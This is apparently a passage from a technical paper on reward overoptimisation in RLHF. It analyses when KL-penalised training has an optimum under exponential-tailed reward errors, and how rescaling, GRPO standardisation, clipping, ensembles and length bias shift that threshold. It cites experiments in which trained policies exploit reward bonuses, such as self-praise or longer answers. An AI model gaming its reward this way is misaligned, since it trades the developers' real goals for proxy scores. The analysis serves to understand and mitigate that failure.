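For a between 0 and 1, hacking still pays, but each unit of it raises the proxy by only 1 − a. Tilting by θ lowers the rate of H from λ to λ − (1 − a)θ, so an optimal policy exists only when β exceeds (1 − a)/λ. The error's own tail rate is still λ, but it no longer sets the threshold by itself. The optimal policy's expected true value is

E[V] = θ − a/(λ − (1 − a)θ).

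The first term is the gain in W and the second is the loss from hacking. With a = 0.5 and λ = 1, the threshold is at β = 0.5, or θ = 2.

| θ = 1/β | β | Mean proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | – | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 3.5 | 2.7 | −0.5 |
| 1.8 | 0.56 | 6.8 | 8.3 | −3.2 |
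| 1.9 | 0.53 | 11.9 | 17.8 | −8.1 |

As β decreases, true value peaks at β = 1 and returns to its starting level by β = 0.67. It then falls towards minus infinity as β approaches 0.5, while the proxy reward keeps rising. All of this happens above the threshold, where every β has a unique optimal policy.

Expected true value under the tilted distribution changes with θ at a rate equal to the covariance of V and U. Here that covariance is 1 − a(1 − a)m², where m is the mean of H. With a = 0.5, it reaches zero at the turning point, m = 2. If λ is below 0.5, m already exceeds 2 under the base policy, so true value falls from the start.

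Changing a moves the threshold and the damage in opposite directions. The table again has λ = 1.

| Cost a | Threshold for β | β at the peak | Mean V, base policy | Mean V at the peak | Mean V with β 1% above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no peak | 0 | no peak | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.29 | −0.1 | 0.44 | −9.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −48.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.14 | −0.9 | 4 | −81 |

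When hacking destroys more true value (a larger a), the threshold is lower because hacking adds less to the proxy. But near the threshold, almost all further proxy reward comes from hacking, and each unit gained this way lowers true value by a/(1 − a) units, which is a ninth of a unit at a = 0.1 and nine units at a = 0.9. A low threshold is therefore no evidence that a proxy is safe to optimise near that threshold. At a = 1, hacking no longer raises the proxy, and the threshold disappears.

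The form of the dependence between error and value matters as much as its strength. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and concludes that when goal and discrepancy are both light-tailed, dependence does not change the nature of the effect. But its light-tailed case is jointly Gaussian, so the tilted policy's expected true value is linear in θ, with slope equal to the covariance of V and U, and cannot rise and then fall. The hacking example is also light-tailed but behaves quite differently. With a = 0.5 and λ = 1, outputs selected for U above a high threshold t have a mean true value of about 3.5 − t.

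Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example has a heavy-tailed discrepancy that tends to be large when the goal is small. The goal is exponential with mean 1, and the discrepancy's tail falls like 1/x^(b−1), where b is a shape parameter. Selecting for a measure above m gives an average goal of about 1/m^(b−1). At m = 10 this is 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.001 for b = 4. The average goal is lower with the lighter tail because a discrepancy that large is then plausible only if the goal is very small.

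Kwa and colleagues give an example in which error depends on true value, even though it averages zero at every level of value. True value V is a standard Gaussian, and the error is Gaussian when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. As the threshold rises, mean true value among the selected outputs should tend to 1, not to 0 as they state, because high scores come almost entirely from outputs with V between −1 and 1, and among those a Gaussian error favours the highest values. The example still supports their point, since mean true value would rise without limit if the error were Gaussian and independent of V.

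### Measured overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall by letting a large reward model stand in for human judgement. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on the labels and optimised against those, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N with N up to 60,000. The gold score first rose and then fell as the proxy score climbed. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score with

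d·(A − B·d) for best-of-N and d·(A − B·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where A and B are positive constants that depend on the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score.

Gao and colleagues noted that if the noise were independent and either Gaussian or bounded within a small range, the gold score would only rise. They attributed the decline mainly to optimisation pushing outputs outside the range the proxy was trained on, where features such as length no longer indicate quality. Kwa and colleagues, who found light-tailed rewards in the models they examined, also suggest that dependence between error and value explains the decline. Independent exponential error would not explain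 a decline under a KL penalty either, because the optimal policy's true value would then rise all the way to the threshold.

Newer experiments show the same curve with rewards that cannot have an exponential tail. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward equal to the weighted share of listed criteria that a judge model marks as satisfied, which always lies between 0 and 100%. On medical questions, a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

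Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, controlled the error directly by adding a fixed bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as praising itself. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the score without the bonus stagnated or fell. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, generally earlier when the feature had been more common among successful answers at the start of training. No hacking appeared in the other two settings, perhaps because the policy rarely produced the feature. Although every error was the same size, its link to value and how often the policy sampled it therefore affected when exploitation began.

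A fixed bonus is enough to produce the whole curve in the model above. If a stays at 0.5 and W stays Gaussian, but H is 10 for 0.1% of outputs and 0 for the rest, the error has an upper limit and every positive β has an optimal policy. As β decreases, mean true value rises from about 0 to 0.55 at β = 1.33, then falls to −2.8 at β = 0.50. It rises again at smaller β because nearly every output already has H = 10 and only W can still improve.

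Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion using a proxy converted to percentiles, so it lies between 0 and 1. They distinguish four patterns: steady improvement, a rise and fall, steady decline, and a fall followed by a rise. For soft best-of-N, they too place the turning point where the covariance of true reward and proxy is zero. Their Theorem 1 states that the curve turns at most once for any bounded true reward. But the curve in the fixed-bonus example turns twice, even when W is limited to ±5 so that true value is bounded. The theorem so needs a further condition, such as that average true reward, as a function of the proxy score, turns at most once.

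*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point with an even simpler case. A proxy that overrates every output by the same amount is wrong everywhere, but optimising it does no harm. The shape depends on how the error relates to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that accuracy fell without first rising in a model trained for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, accuracy on 84 test questions dropped from 50% to 33%, while the proxy reward rose and the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01 nats. If that divergence were for whole answers, policies so close to the base could differ in accuracy by at most about 8 percentage points, and much of the drop would have to be sampling noise. The logged divergence is more likely an average per token, which would make the divergence of a whole answer far larger.

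The amount of training data can also determine where true value stops rising. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score they reached grew roughly like √(log M), both for best-of-N and for tilting. Their theoretical model has Gaussian true rewards with standard deviation σ, and it limits the gain to

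σ·√(2·min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Once the divergence exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit, because the comparisons contain too little information about which responses are best. The limit accounts for a plateau, but the decline needs another explanation.

How the proxy reward grows with KL is better evidence about the tail than how the true score changes. In the exponential hacking example, true value at high divergence falls almost in proportion to KL, as in Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-N. But the example's proxy reward also grows in proportion to KL, while their proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to the square root of KL, as Gaussian rewards would. This is only weak evidence against an exponential tail, because Gao and colleagues could not fit the proxy scores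 well and their best-of-N runs reached only about 10 nats.

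## Why does rescaling the reward move the threshold?

Suppose a developer multiplies every reward by a positive constant c. Outputs keep their ranking, but an error of x becomes an error of cx, so the new tail is

P(cX > x) = P(X > x/c) = C·exp(−(λ/c)·x).

The tail rate is now λ/c and the critical coefficient is cβc. The objective shows the same thing:

E[cU] − β·KL(π‖π₀) = c·( E[U] − (β/c)·KL(π‖π₀) ).

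Multiplying the whole objective by c doesn't change which policy is best, so training on cU with coefficient β has the same optimum as training on U with coefficient β/c. The optimal policy depends on the reward and β only through their ratio, a fact that Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) use in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. Adding a constant to the reward shifts every policy's score equally, so it doesn't change the optimum.

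For example, let λ = 4, so that βc = 0.25. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy has a mean error of 0.5, twice the base policy's, and a divergence of 0.31 nats. If the developer multiplies the reward by 10 and leaves β at 0.5, the tail rate drops to 0.4, βc rises to 2.5, and no optimal policy exists. Raising β to 5 would restore the old policy.

### Where the scale comes from

Reward models for RLHF usually learn from pairs of answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loss that trains the model to score the preferred answer above the rejected one. In the standard version, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)), where r_A and r_B are their scores. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so the zero point is arbitrary.

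The reward's scale depends on how consistent the judgements are. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, the fitted reward difference is 1. At 95% it is 2.9, and at 99% it is 4.6. If all the labels agree, increasing the difference always lowers the loss, so the scale depends on when training stops.

Decisions about data can therefore move the threshold unintentionally. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes a reward model for helpfulness trained on 66,000 pairs. Another model had judged each pair four times, and the developers kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than 1. Dropping close calls should make the remaining labels more consistent, which would increase the scale of the reward and raise βc.

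Some developers also adjust the reward model's final scores. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) shifted the reward so that human demonstrations averaged zero, which doesn't change the optimal policy. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation does change the threshold, but different errors can still have different thresholds afterward.

| Error, rescaled to standard deviation 1 | βc |
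|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 (every positive β works) |
| Gamma, k = 100 | 0.1 |
| Laplace (exponential tails on both sides) | 0.71 |
| Exponential | 1 |
| Zero for 99% of outputs, exponential for 1% | 7.1 |

The standard deviation mostly reflects ordinary outputs, while the threshold depends only on the far tail. When flaws are rare, the standard deviation is small compared with 1/λ, so standardising magnifies the tail. Developers standardise U rather than X, so the spread of true value also affects the threshold. If V is a standard Gaussian and X is exponential with λ = 1, dividing U by its standard deviation of √2 lowers βc to 0.71.

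### Dividing by the spread of a group

DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, this algorithm samples a group of outputs from the current policy, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation, s. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason for dividing by s, that it makes signals comparable across prompts with different reward ranges. If the KL penalty is not also divided by s, its effective coefficient in units of the original reward is βs.

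Unlike a fixed rescaling, s changes as the policy changes. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that, for very large groups, the reward term is the expected reward divided by the standard deviation under the current policy. Combine this with the ordinary KL penalty and a purely exponential error. The tilted standard deviation is 1/(λ − θ), and training comes to rest where θ = 1/(βs). Solving the two equations gives

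βs = (1 + β)/λ = (1 + β)·βc.

The effective coefficient is above the threshold for every positive β, and β is now its relative distance from the threshold. With λ = 1, a nominal β of 0.1 gives the same policy as an unstandardised β of 1.1, with a mean error of 11 and a divergence of 7.6 nats. A nominal β of 0.04 gives a mean error of 26 and a divergence of 22 nats, and a nominal β of 0.001 gives a mean error of 1,001 and a divergence of 993 nats. The resting point is stable because a stronger tilt increases s, which strengthens the penalty relative to the reward.

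This protection requires the standard deviation to grow without limit near the threshold, which happens when the extra power-law factor x^(−p) has p ≤ 3. With p = 4, λ = 1 and errors of at least 1, the standard deviation at the threshold is only 0.87, so training has no fixed point for β below about 1.15, whatever the scale of the original reward.

Real groups are small, which limits how large a standardised reward can be. In a group of G outputs, it cannot exceed √(G − 1), which is 3.9 for the 16 outputs per question that DeepSeek used. This limit works like a clip, although at β = 0.001 it still allows weights as large as exp(3,900). In a group of two, standardising keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. For larger groups, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) found no closed form for the distortion. In its example with a bonus for diverse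 answers, standardising moved the calculated resting point by up to 0.19 in probability, and trained models with 9 billion parameters came within 0.01 of the calculated values.

If the developer instead subtracts the penalty from the reward before standardising, s divides both terms and β keeps its original meaning for a single prompt. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) argues against this because it distorts the balance between prompts. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO in effect maximises 2·arcsin(√q), where q is the probability of a right answer. Because this function is nonlinear, a penalty inside it has a different effect from one outside it.

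GRPO's penalty also differs from the textbook one. Vojnovic and Yun find that, at a resting point, it acts essentially like KL(π₀‖π), the divergence with its arguments swapped. As noted earlier, no coefficient on that divergence can restrain an unbounded reward, so only the bound on standardised rewards prevents the problem. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a later version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean without dividing by s and corrects the penalty's gradient.

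Even a correct estimate of the divergence can give the wrong gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that if the log ratio of new to base probability is added directly to the loss, its average gradient is zero. A run with β set to 1 can then have, on average, no penalty. Subtracting the same log ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient when training uses fresh samples from the current policy.

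### Sums and averages over tokens

A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) defines the divergence of a whole answer as the expected sum of the divergences at each token. If an answer has 1,000 tokens and the divergence at each is 0.01 nats, the total is 10 nats.

If the objective subtracts β times the average KL per token from the reward for the whole answer, the coefficient on the whole answer's KL is β/T, where T is the number of tokens. With β = 0.1 and T = 1,000, this coefficient is 0.0001. Lengthening answers to 10,000 tokens would lower it to 0.00001 without any change to β.

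But an average in the formula does not always have this effect. *DeepSeek-V3.2* averages both the reward term and the penalty over an answer's T tokens. Even though every token carries the same reward signal, the gradient of the averaged reward term is 1/T times the gradient of the whole answer's expected reward. The penalty shrinks by the same factor, so for answers of equal length the effective coefficient is still β.

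*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an older arrangement in which the reward comes at the end of the answer and each token gets its own penalty. The penalties add up, so β applies to the whole answer. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that penalising the cumulative divergence may discourage long answers.

### Coefficients in recent training runs

Published KL coefficients are mostly well below 1. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) used 0.02 and 0.03 against a learned reward model. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* used 0.02 in most runs, a value chosen ad hoc to reach a divergence that seemed reasonable. *ReviewGuard* (2026), on models that assist peer review, used 0.1. Vojnovic and Yun cite a default of 0.04 in TRL, a software library for this kind of training. DeepSeek used 0.001 for R1, and *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear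 GRPO* (2026) used 0.0001 in one set of experiments, with standardisation switched off.

If an exponential tail continued forever, each β would require a minimum tail rate. In the table, β is the coefficient for a whole answer with an unstandardised reward.

| β | λ must exceed | Each extra unit of error must cut the probability by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 22,000 times |
| 0.04 | 25 | 7 × 10¹⁰ times |
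| 0.02 | 50 | 5 × 10²¹ times |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10⁴³⁴ times |

An exponential error with a standard deviation of 1 has λ = 1, so even β = 0.1 would be only a tenth of the threshold. Under large-group standardisation, every β from 0.001 to 0.1 would give an optimal policy, but its mean error would range from 11 times the base policy's at β = 0.1 to 1,001 times at β = 0.001.

Many recent runs have no KL penalty. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) disabled it so that only the reward would shape the policy. *iGRPO* (2026) compared several small coefficients, found little difference, and chose β = 0 for simplicity. *AGPO* (2026) reports 77.2% accuracy on the MATH benchmark at β = 0 and 76.3% at β = 0.001. With no penalty, any reward without an upper limit leaves the objective unbounded, even if its error is Gaussian.

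For much of this training, the calculation doesn't apply because the reward has an upper limit. In R1's mathematical training, a correct answer earned 1 and an incorrect one earned 0, with an additional reward for correct formatting. The second stage of R1's reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used learned, preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. It limited the hacking by shortening training on these rewards rather than by raising β.

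They also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. As in the earlier example of resets, the tilts add up, so the effective coefficient in round i is β/i if every round converges. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point. R1-Zero, a version trained without human-written examples, went through 26 rounds of 400 steps. Ignoring standardisation, a coefficient of 0.001 would have fallen to about 0.00004 by the last round.

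Raising β within the usual range may not prevent hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a 14-billion-parameter judge, with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every setting. This doesn't show that β was below a threshold in these runs, because true value can also decrease when β is well above the threshold if error and value are linked.

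### Transformations that change the tail

Multiplying the reward moves the threshold, but a nonlinear transformation can remove it or make every β fail. Clipping removes it by giving the reward an upper limit. *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (2025), for example, clips an adjusted reward to between −3 and 3. If an exponential error with λ = 1 is clipped at 3, every positive β has an optimal policy. As β falls to zero, this policy approaches the base policy restricted to errors above 3, and its KL divergence from the base policy approaches 3 nats. The mean unclipped error approaches 4, because errors of 3 and 30 receive the same clipped reward.

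A sigmoid, which maps all rewards into a fixed range, also removes the threshold. The transformation should apply to each output's reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that limiting only the policy's expected reward does not prevent catastrophic failure under heavy-tailed error, because near-optimal policies can still have no more true value than the base policy. With exponential error, limiting the expected reward does restore a finite maximum, because even unlimited divergence would then produce only a limited gain.

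Powers show how narrow the exponential case is. Keep true value constant, and let the reward be X^a, where X is exponential with rate λ. Then

P(X^a > x) = exp(−λ·x^(1/a)).

For a above 1, this tail is heavier than any exponential, so no β gives an optimal policy. For a below 1, it is lighter than any exponential, so an optimal policy exists for every positive β, but that policy can still be bad. With λ = 1, a = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the optimal policy's errors centre on about 360, compared with a mean of 1 under the base policy. With a = 1.1 and β = 2, the reweighting outgrows the falling probability only at errors above 1,000, which have a base probability below exp(−1,000).

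Training for the best of several attempts also transforms the reward. Matrenok and colleagues prove that training on the highest reward among k outputs has the same optimum as ordinary training on a transformed reward, whose slope at r is k·F(r)^(k−1). Here F(r) is the share of the optimal policy's outputs with rewards of at most r. For very high rewards, F is close to 1 and the slope approaches k, so an exponential tail with rate λ becomes one with rate λ/k. Training for the best of four attempts therefore multiplies βc by four. This happens because a rare, enormous error is about four times as likely to appear among four outputs as in one.

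Replacing each reward with its win rate, the proportion of base-policy outputs that it beats, removes both the threshold and the dependence on scale. For an exponential error with λ = 1, ordinary training at β = 0.1 has no optimum with the raw reward, but with the win rate it gives a mean error of 2.9 at a KL divergence of 1.3 nats. As β falls further, the mean error grows only like log(1/β).

Such transformations also change what the developer is asking for. Suppose one way of answering always earns a reward of 5, while another earns 100 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. The average rewards are 5 and 10, so the second way is better. Clipping rewards at 3 changes the averages to 3 and 0.3, which reverses the preference. This helps if the reward of 100 was an error, but misstates the goal if the answer was a real breakthrough.

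The same problem arises in the earlier example where true value has rate 0.5 and error has rate 1. Clipping U at 3 would keep mean true value below 6 for every β, whereas without clipping it is 202 at β = 2.02. A developer who expects very high scores to be mostly errors has a good reason to clip, but cannot confirm this from the distribution of U.

### Averaging several reward models

Averaging reward models reduces their errors without shrinking the true value. If n models have independent exponential errors with rate λ, each error is divided by n in the average, which raises its tail rate to nλ. The average error then follows a gamma distribution with shape n and rate nλ, so the critical coefficient falls from βc to βc/n. With λ = 1, averaging ten models would lower the threshold from 1 to 0.1. More generally, if a reward is a weighted sum of parts with independent exponential errors,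 the part with the largest ratio of weight to tail rate sets the threshold.

Averaging doesn't shrink errors that all the models share. If each model has an individual error with rate 1 plus a common error with rate 2, averaging two models lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.5, and adding more models doesn't lower it further.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) calculate a similar limit for ordinary accuracy in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*. They model equally good predictors whose scores are Gaussian with correlation η. In their formula, m predictors are equivalent to m/(1 + η(m − 1)) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/η. At a correlation of 0.2, ten predictors are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that number above five.

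Averaging reward models doesn't necessarily lower the threshold, even when their errors have a low overall correlation. Suppose each model has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation 1, and all of them share a flaw that adds an exponential error with λ = 1 to 1% of outputs. Their errors have a correlation of only about 2%, but averaging any number of models leaves βc at 1. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* makes the more general point that small prediction errors under the base policy don't guarantee a good optimised policy, because exponential weighting amplifies errors where the reward is high.

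### One coefficient for many prompts

Training usually covers many prompts with a single β. The objective averages over prompts, so each has its own tilted distribution and its own threshold. If 99% of prompts have λ = 4 and the rest have λ = 1, the thresholds are 0.25 and 1. At β = 0.5 no overall optimum exists, because the objective is unbounded on the prompts with λ = 1. Raising β to 1.1 restores an optimum but reduces the gain in true value on the other 99%. If true value on those prompts is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the mean gain falls from 2 to 0.91.

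The alternative is to vary the penalty. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, different domains benefit from different strengths of KL regularisation, and mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. Matrenok and colleagues show that maximising the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts is equivalent to ordinary training with a separate coefficient for each prompt,

β/( k·(1 − q)^(k−1) ),

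where q is the optimal policy's success rate on that prompt. For k = 4, the coefficient is 250β when q is 90% and 0.34β when q is 10%. This concentrates optimisation on hard prompts. It suits answers that a program can check, but a learned reward might be least reliable on exactly those prompts.

Standardising rewards within each prompt also makes the effective penalty vary between prompts. For right-or-wrong rewards and a strong penalty, *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) shows that the divergence between the starting policy and the optimum is about 1/(2β²) after standardisation, whatever the starting success rate q₀. Without standardisation, it is about q₀(1 − q₀)/(2β²), so the divergence is about 25 times smaller for a prompt with a 1% success rate than for one with a 50% success rate.

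When every prompt has purely exponential error, dividing each prompt's reward by its standard deviation under the base policy gives every prompt a threshold of 1. But if errors affect only 1% of outputs on some prompts, the threshold for those prompts becomes 7.1. With β set to 1.1 for all prompts, the objective would then have an optimum on the prompts where large errors are frequent but not on those where they are rare.

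## What does the threshold look like in a language model with finite outputs?

The threshold has so far depended on reward errors with no upper limit, but a language model with a maximum output length has finitely many outputs, so its errors are bounded. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, it has roughly 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs. The partition function is therefore a finite sum, and every positive β has exactly one optimal policy. As β falls to zero, that policy approaches the base policy restricted to the highest-scoring outputs, a result Dymetman proves for right-or-wrong rewards. The optimal policy's KL divergence from the base policy never exceeds log(1/p), where p is the total base probability of those outputs.

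This bound can be too high to matter. If each token of a 1,000-token answer has a base probability of 1/e, the whole answer has a probability of exp(−1,000), and the bound is 1,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues note that a finite set of outputs cannot have a heavy tail in the technical sense. They therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. An error can likewise be effectively exponential if its distribution follows an exponential curve up to some maximum value.

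### An exponential with a ceiling

Let the error have a density proportional to exp(−λx) between 0 and a ceiling B, with no errors above B, and let true value be constant. The tilted density is then proportional to exp((θ − λ)x) over the same range. It slopes down when θ is below λ and up when θ is above λ. At θ = λ, which is β = βc, it is flat, so the error is uniform between 0 and B and its mean is B/2. In general,

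mean = B/(1 − exp(−s)) − B/s, where s = (θ − λ)·B.

The table is for λ = 1. The values of 0.83 and 0.67 stand for θ = 1.2 and θ = 1.5.

| β | Mean error, B = 20 | KL divergence, B = 20 (nats) | Mean error, B = 200 | Mean error, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1.25 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 7.0 | 100 | no optimal policy |
| 0.83 | 15.4 | 12.9 | 195 | no optimal policy |
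| 0.67 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 198 | no optimal policy |

Well above βc, the ceiling has little effect because the tilted policy rarely produces errors that large. Below βc, most of the probability lies near the ceiling. The two sides are symmetric, so the mean error is 4.6 at θ = 0.8 and 4.6 below the ceiling at θ = 1.2.

The mean error divided by B depends only on s. It rises from 1/4 to 3/4 as s goes from −3.6 to 3.6, which is a range of θ about 7.2/B wide. With B = 20, this rise happens as β falls from 1.22 to 0.85. With B = 200, it happens as β falls from 1.018 to 0.982, so a developer who lowered β in steps of 0.05 would see the mean error jump. As B grows further, the range shrinks towards the single point at which the uncapped problem stops having an optimum.

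If the ceiling B is low, the transition is too gradual to see. When B = 5/λ, for example, the mean rises from a quarter of B at θ = 0.28λ to three quarters of B at θ = 1.72λ. The threshold is therefore recognisable only if the error stays exponential over a range many times longer than 1/λ.

### How a length bias produces an exponential tail

A reward that rises with the length of an answer can produce such an error. Suppose each token adds c to the error, true value does not depend on length, and the base policy stops with the same probability h at every token. The chance that an answer runs past n tokens is (1 − h)ⁿ. An error above x requires more than x/c tokens, so

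P(X > x) = (1 − h)^(x/c) = exp(−λx), with λ = −ln(1 − h)/c,

whenever x is a multiple of c. The critical coefficient is

βc = c/(−ln(1 − h)).

When h is small, the threshold is close to c/h, which is c times the mean length of a base answer. This is the average error that length contributes under the base policy.

If h = 0.005, which gives a mean length of 200 tokens, and the bias per token is c = 0.001, then βc is about 0.20. If base answers averaged 2,000 tokens with the same bias per token, βc would be about 2.

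Tilting multiplies the probability of an n-token answer by exp(θcn). The new lengths are also geometric, with a stopping probability of

h′ = 1 − (1 − h)·exp(c/β).

The optimal policy differs from the base policy only in how often it stops, so the relative probabilities of answers of the same length don't change.

| β | Stopping probability, no limit | Mean length, no limit | KL, no limit (nats) | Mean length, limit of 8,000 | Mean length, limit of 16,000 |
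|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.5% | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.4 | 0.25% | 400 | 0.30 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.25 | 0.10% | 990 | 2.4 | 990 | 990 |
| 0.21 | 0.025% | 4,000 | 16 | 2,800 | 3,700 |
| βc ≈ 0.20 | – | no optimal policy | – | 4,100 | 8,100 |
| 0.15 | – | no optimal policy | – | 7,500 | 15,500 |

Below βc, only the length limit keeps answers finite. At β = 0.15 with a limit of 8,000 tokens, a quarter of the answers reach the limit, and about four fifths of the rest end within 1,000 tokens of it. At this β, doubling the limit roughly doubles the mean length, but at β = 0.25 it makes no visible difference.

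Training could plausibly reach these policies. The base policy would produce a 4,000-token answer only about once in 500 million samples. But training can lower the stopping probability a little at a time, and at each stage the longer answers among the policy's own samples score higher. Monitoring KL divergence per token would give little warning, since it would be only 0.004 nats at β = 0.21.

At typical penalty coefficients, even a small bias of this kind exceeds the threshold. With β = 0.02, a common value in the runs described earlier, and 200-token base answers, an optimum exists without a length limit only if c is below 0.0001, or one unit of reward per 10,000 tokens.

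### When the stopping probability is not constant

A real model's stopping probability varies from token to token, and the tail of its output length depends on how low that probability can go. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2022) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers always ends its text eventually. The proof implies that the stopping probability never falls below some positive ε, because the vectors inside the model stay within a bounded region however long the text becomes. The chance of exceeding n tokens is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so a constant bias of c per token gives a threshold no higher than c/(−ln(1 − ε)).

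The floor may be far too low to help. If ε is one in a million and c is 0.001, the argument guarantees an optimum without a length limit only for β above 1,000. Other architectures may have no floor. Du and colleagues construct a recurrent network whose stopping probability at token t is 1/(t + 1). It always stops, but its chance of exceeding n tokens is 1/(n + 1). If each token added a constant bias, the error would have a power-law tail, and no β would give an optimum.

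Measurements of real output lengths appear to support the constant-probability model, at least for ordinary language models. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed billions of requests to Alibaba's cloud service. It found that exponential distributions closely fitted the output lengths of ordinary language models, with one obvious exception, and it describes these lengths as memoryless. For reasoning models, the distribution of reasoning lengths had two peaks. *Large-Scale LLM Inference with Heterogeneous Workloads* (2026) also finds roughly geometric decay within task categories, though it does not treat the lengths as exactly geometric.

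These distributions pool many prompts, but the penalised objective has a separate tilted distribution for each prompt. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) generated 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and tested which distributions fit the response lengths. An exponential distribution passed a standard goodness-of-fit test for only 10.7% of the prompts, while a log-t distribution, in which the logarithm of the length follows Student's t, passed for 93.1%. On average, the 90th percentile of length was 4.6 times the median and the 99th was 10.8 times the median, compared with 3.3 and 6.6 for an exponential distribution.

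The test is weaker evidence about the far tail than about the overall shape. An exponential makes very short answers the most common, so it can fail the test because of short answers alone. A hundred responses also provide little evidence about events rarer than 1%. But the ratios suggest that lengths for a single prompt often have a heavier tail than an exponential over the range these samples cover.

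The same paper's explanation is that some answers go through long stretches in which stopping is very unlikely, such as the inside of a JSON object, which needs a closing bracket. If stopping rates vary between answers and their density near zero behaves like p^(α−1), where p is the rate, the chance of exceeding n tokens falls like 1/n^α. For a fixed-depth transformer with ordinary sampling, the floor on the stopping rate contradicts this assumption, so the power law must eventually give way to an exponential, though outputs may reach the length limit first.

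When answer lengths follow a power law, the value of β below which a large share of the optimal policy's answers reach the length limit rises with the limit, instead of staying near 0.20 as it does for geometric lengths. Suppose the chance of exceeding n tokens is (100/n)² for n above 100, which also gives a mean of 200, and c is still 0.001. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, about 40% of the optimal policy's answers reach the limit at β = 0.9, where geometric lengths would average 257 tokens. With a limit of 100,000, more than half reach it even at β = 7.

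Repetition can also make the stopping probability collapse. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that severe looping, which had become less common as models improved, has returned in reasoning models. Top-p sampling can make loops inescapable because it draws only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) proves that if this share is above one half, a loop's next token is the only candidate exactly when its probability before truncation is at least that share. If this holds at every position in the loop, the text repeats until it reaches the token limit. The floor on the stopping probability no longer applies, because the sampling rule sets that probability to zero.

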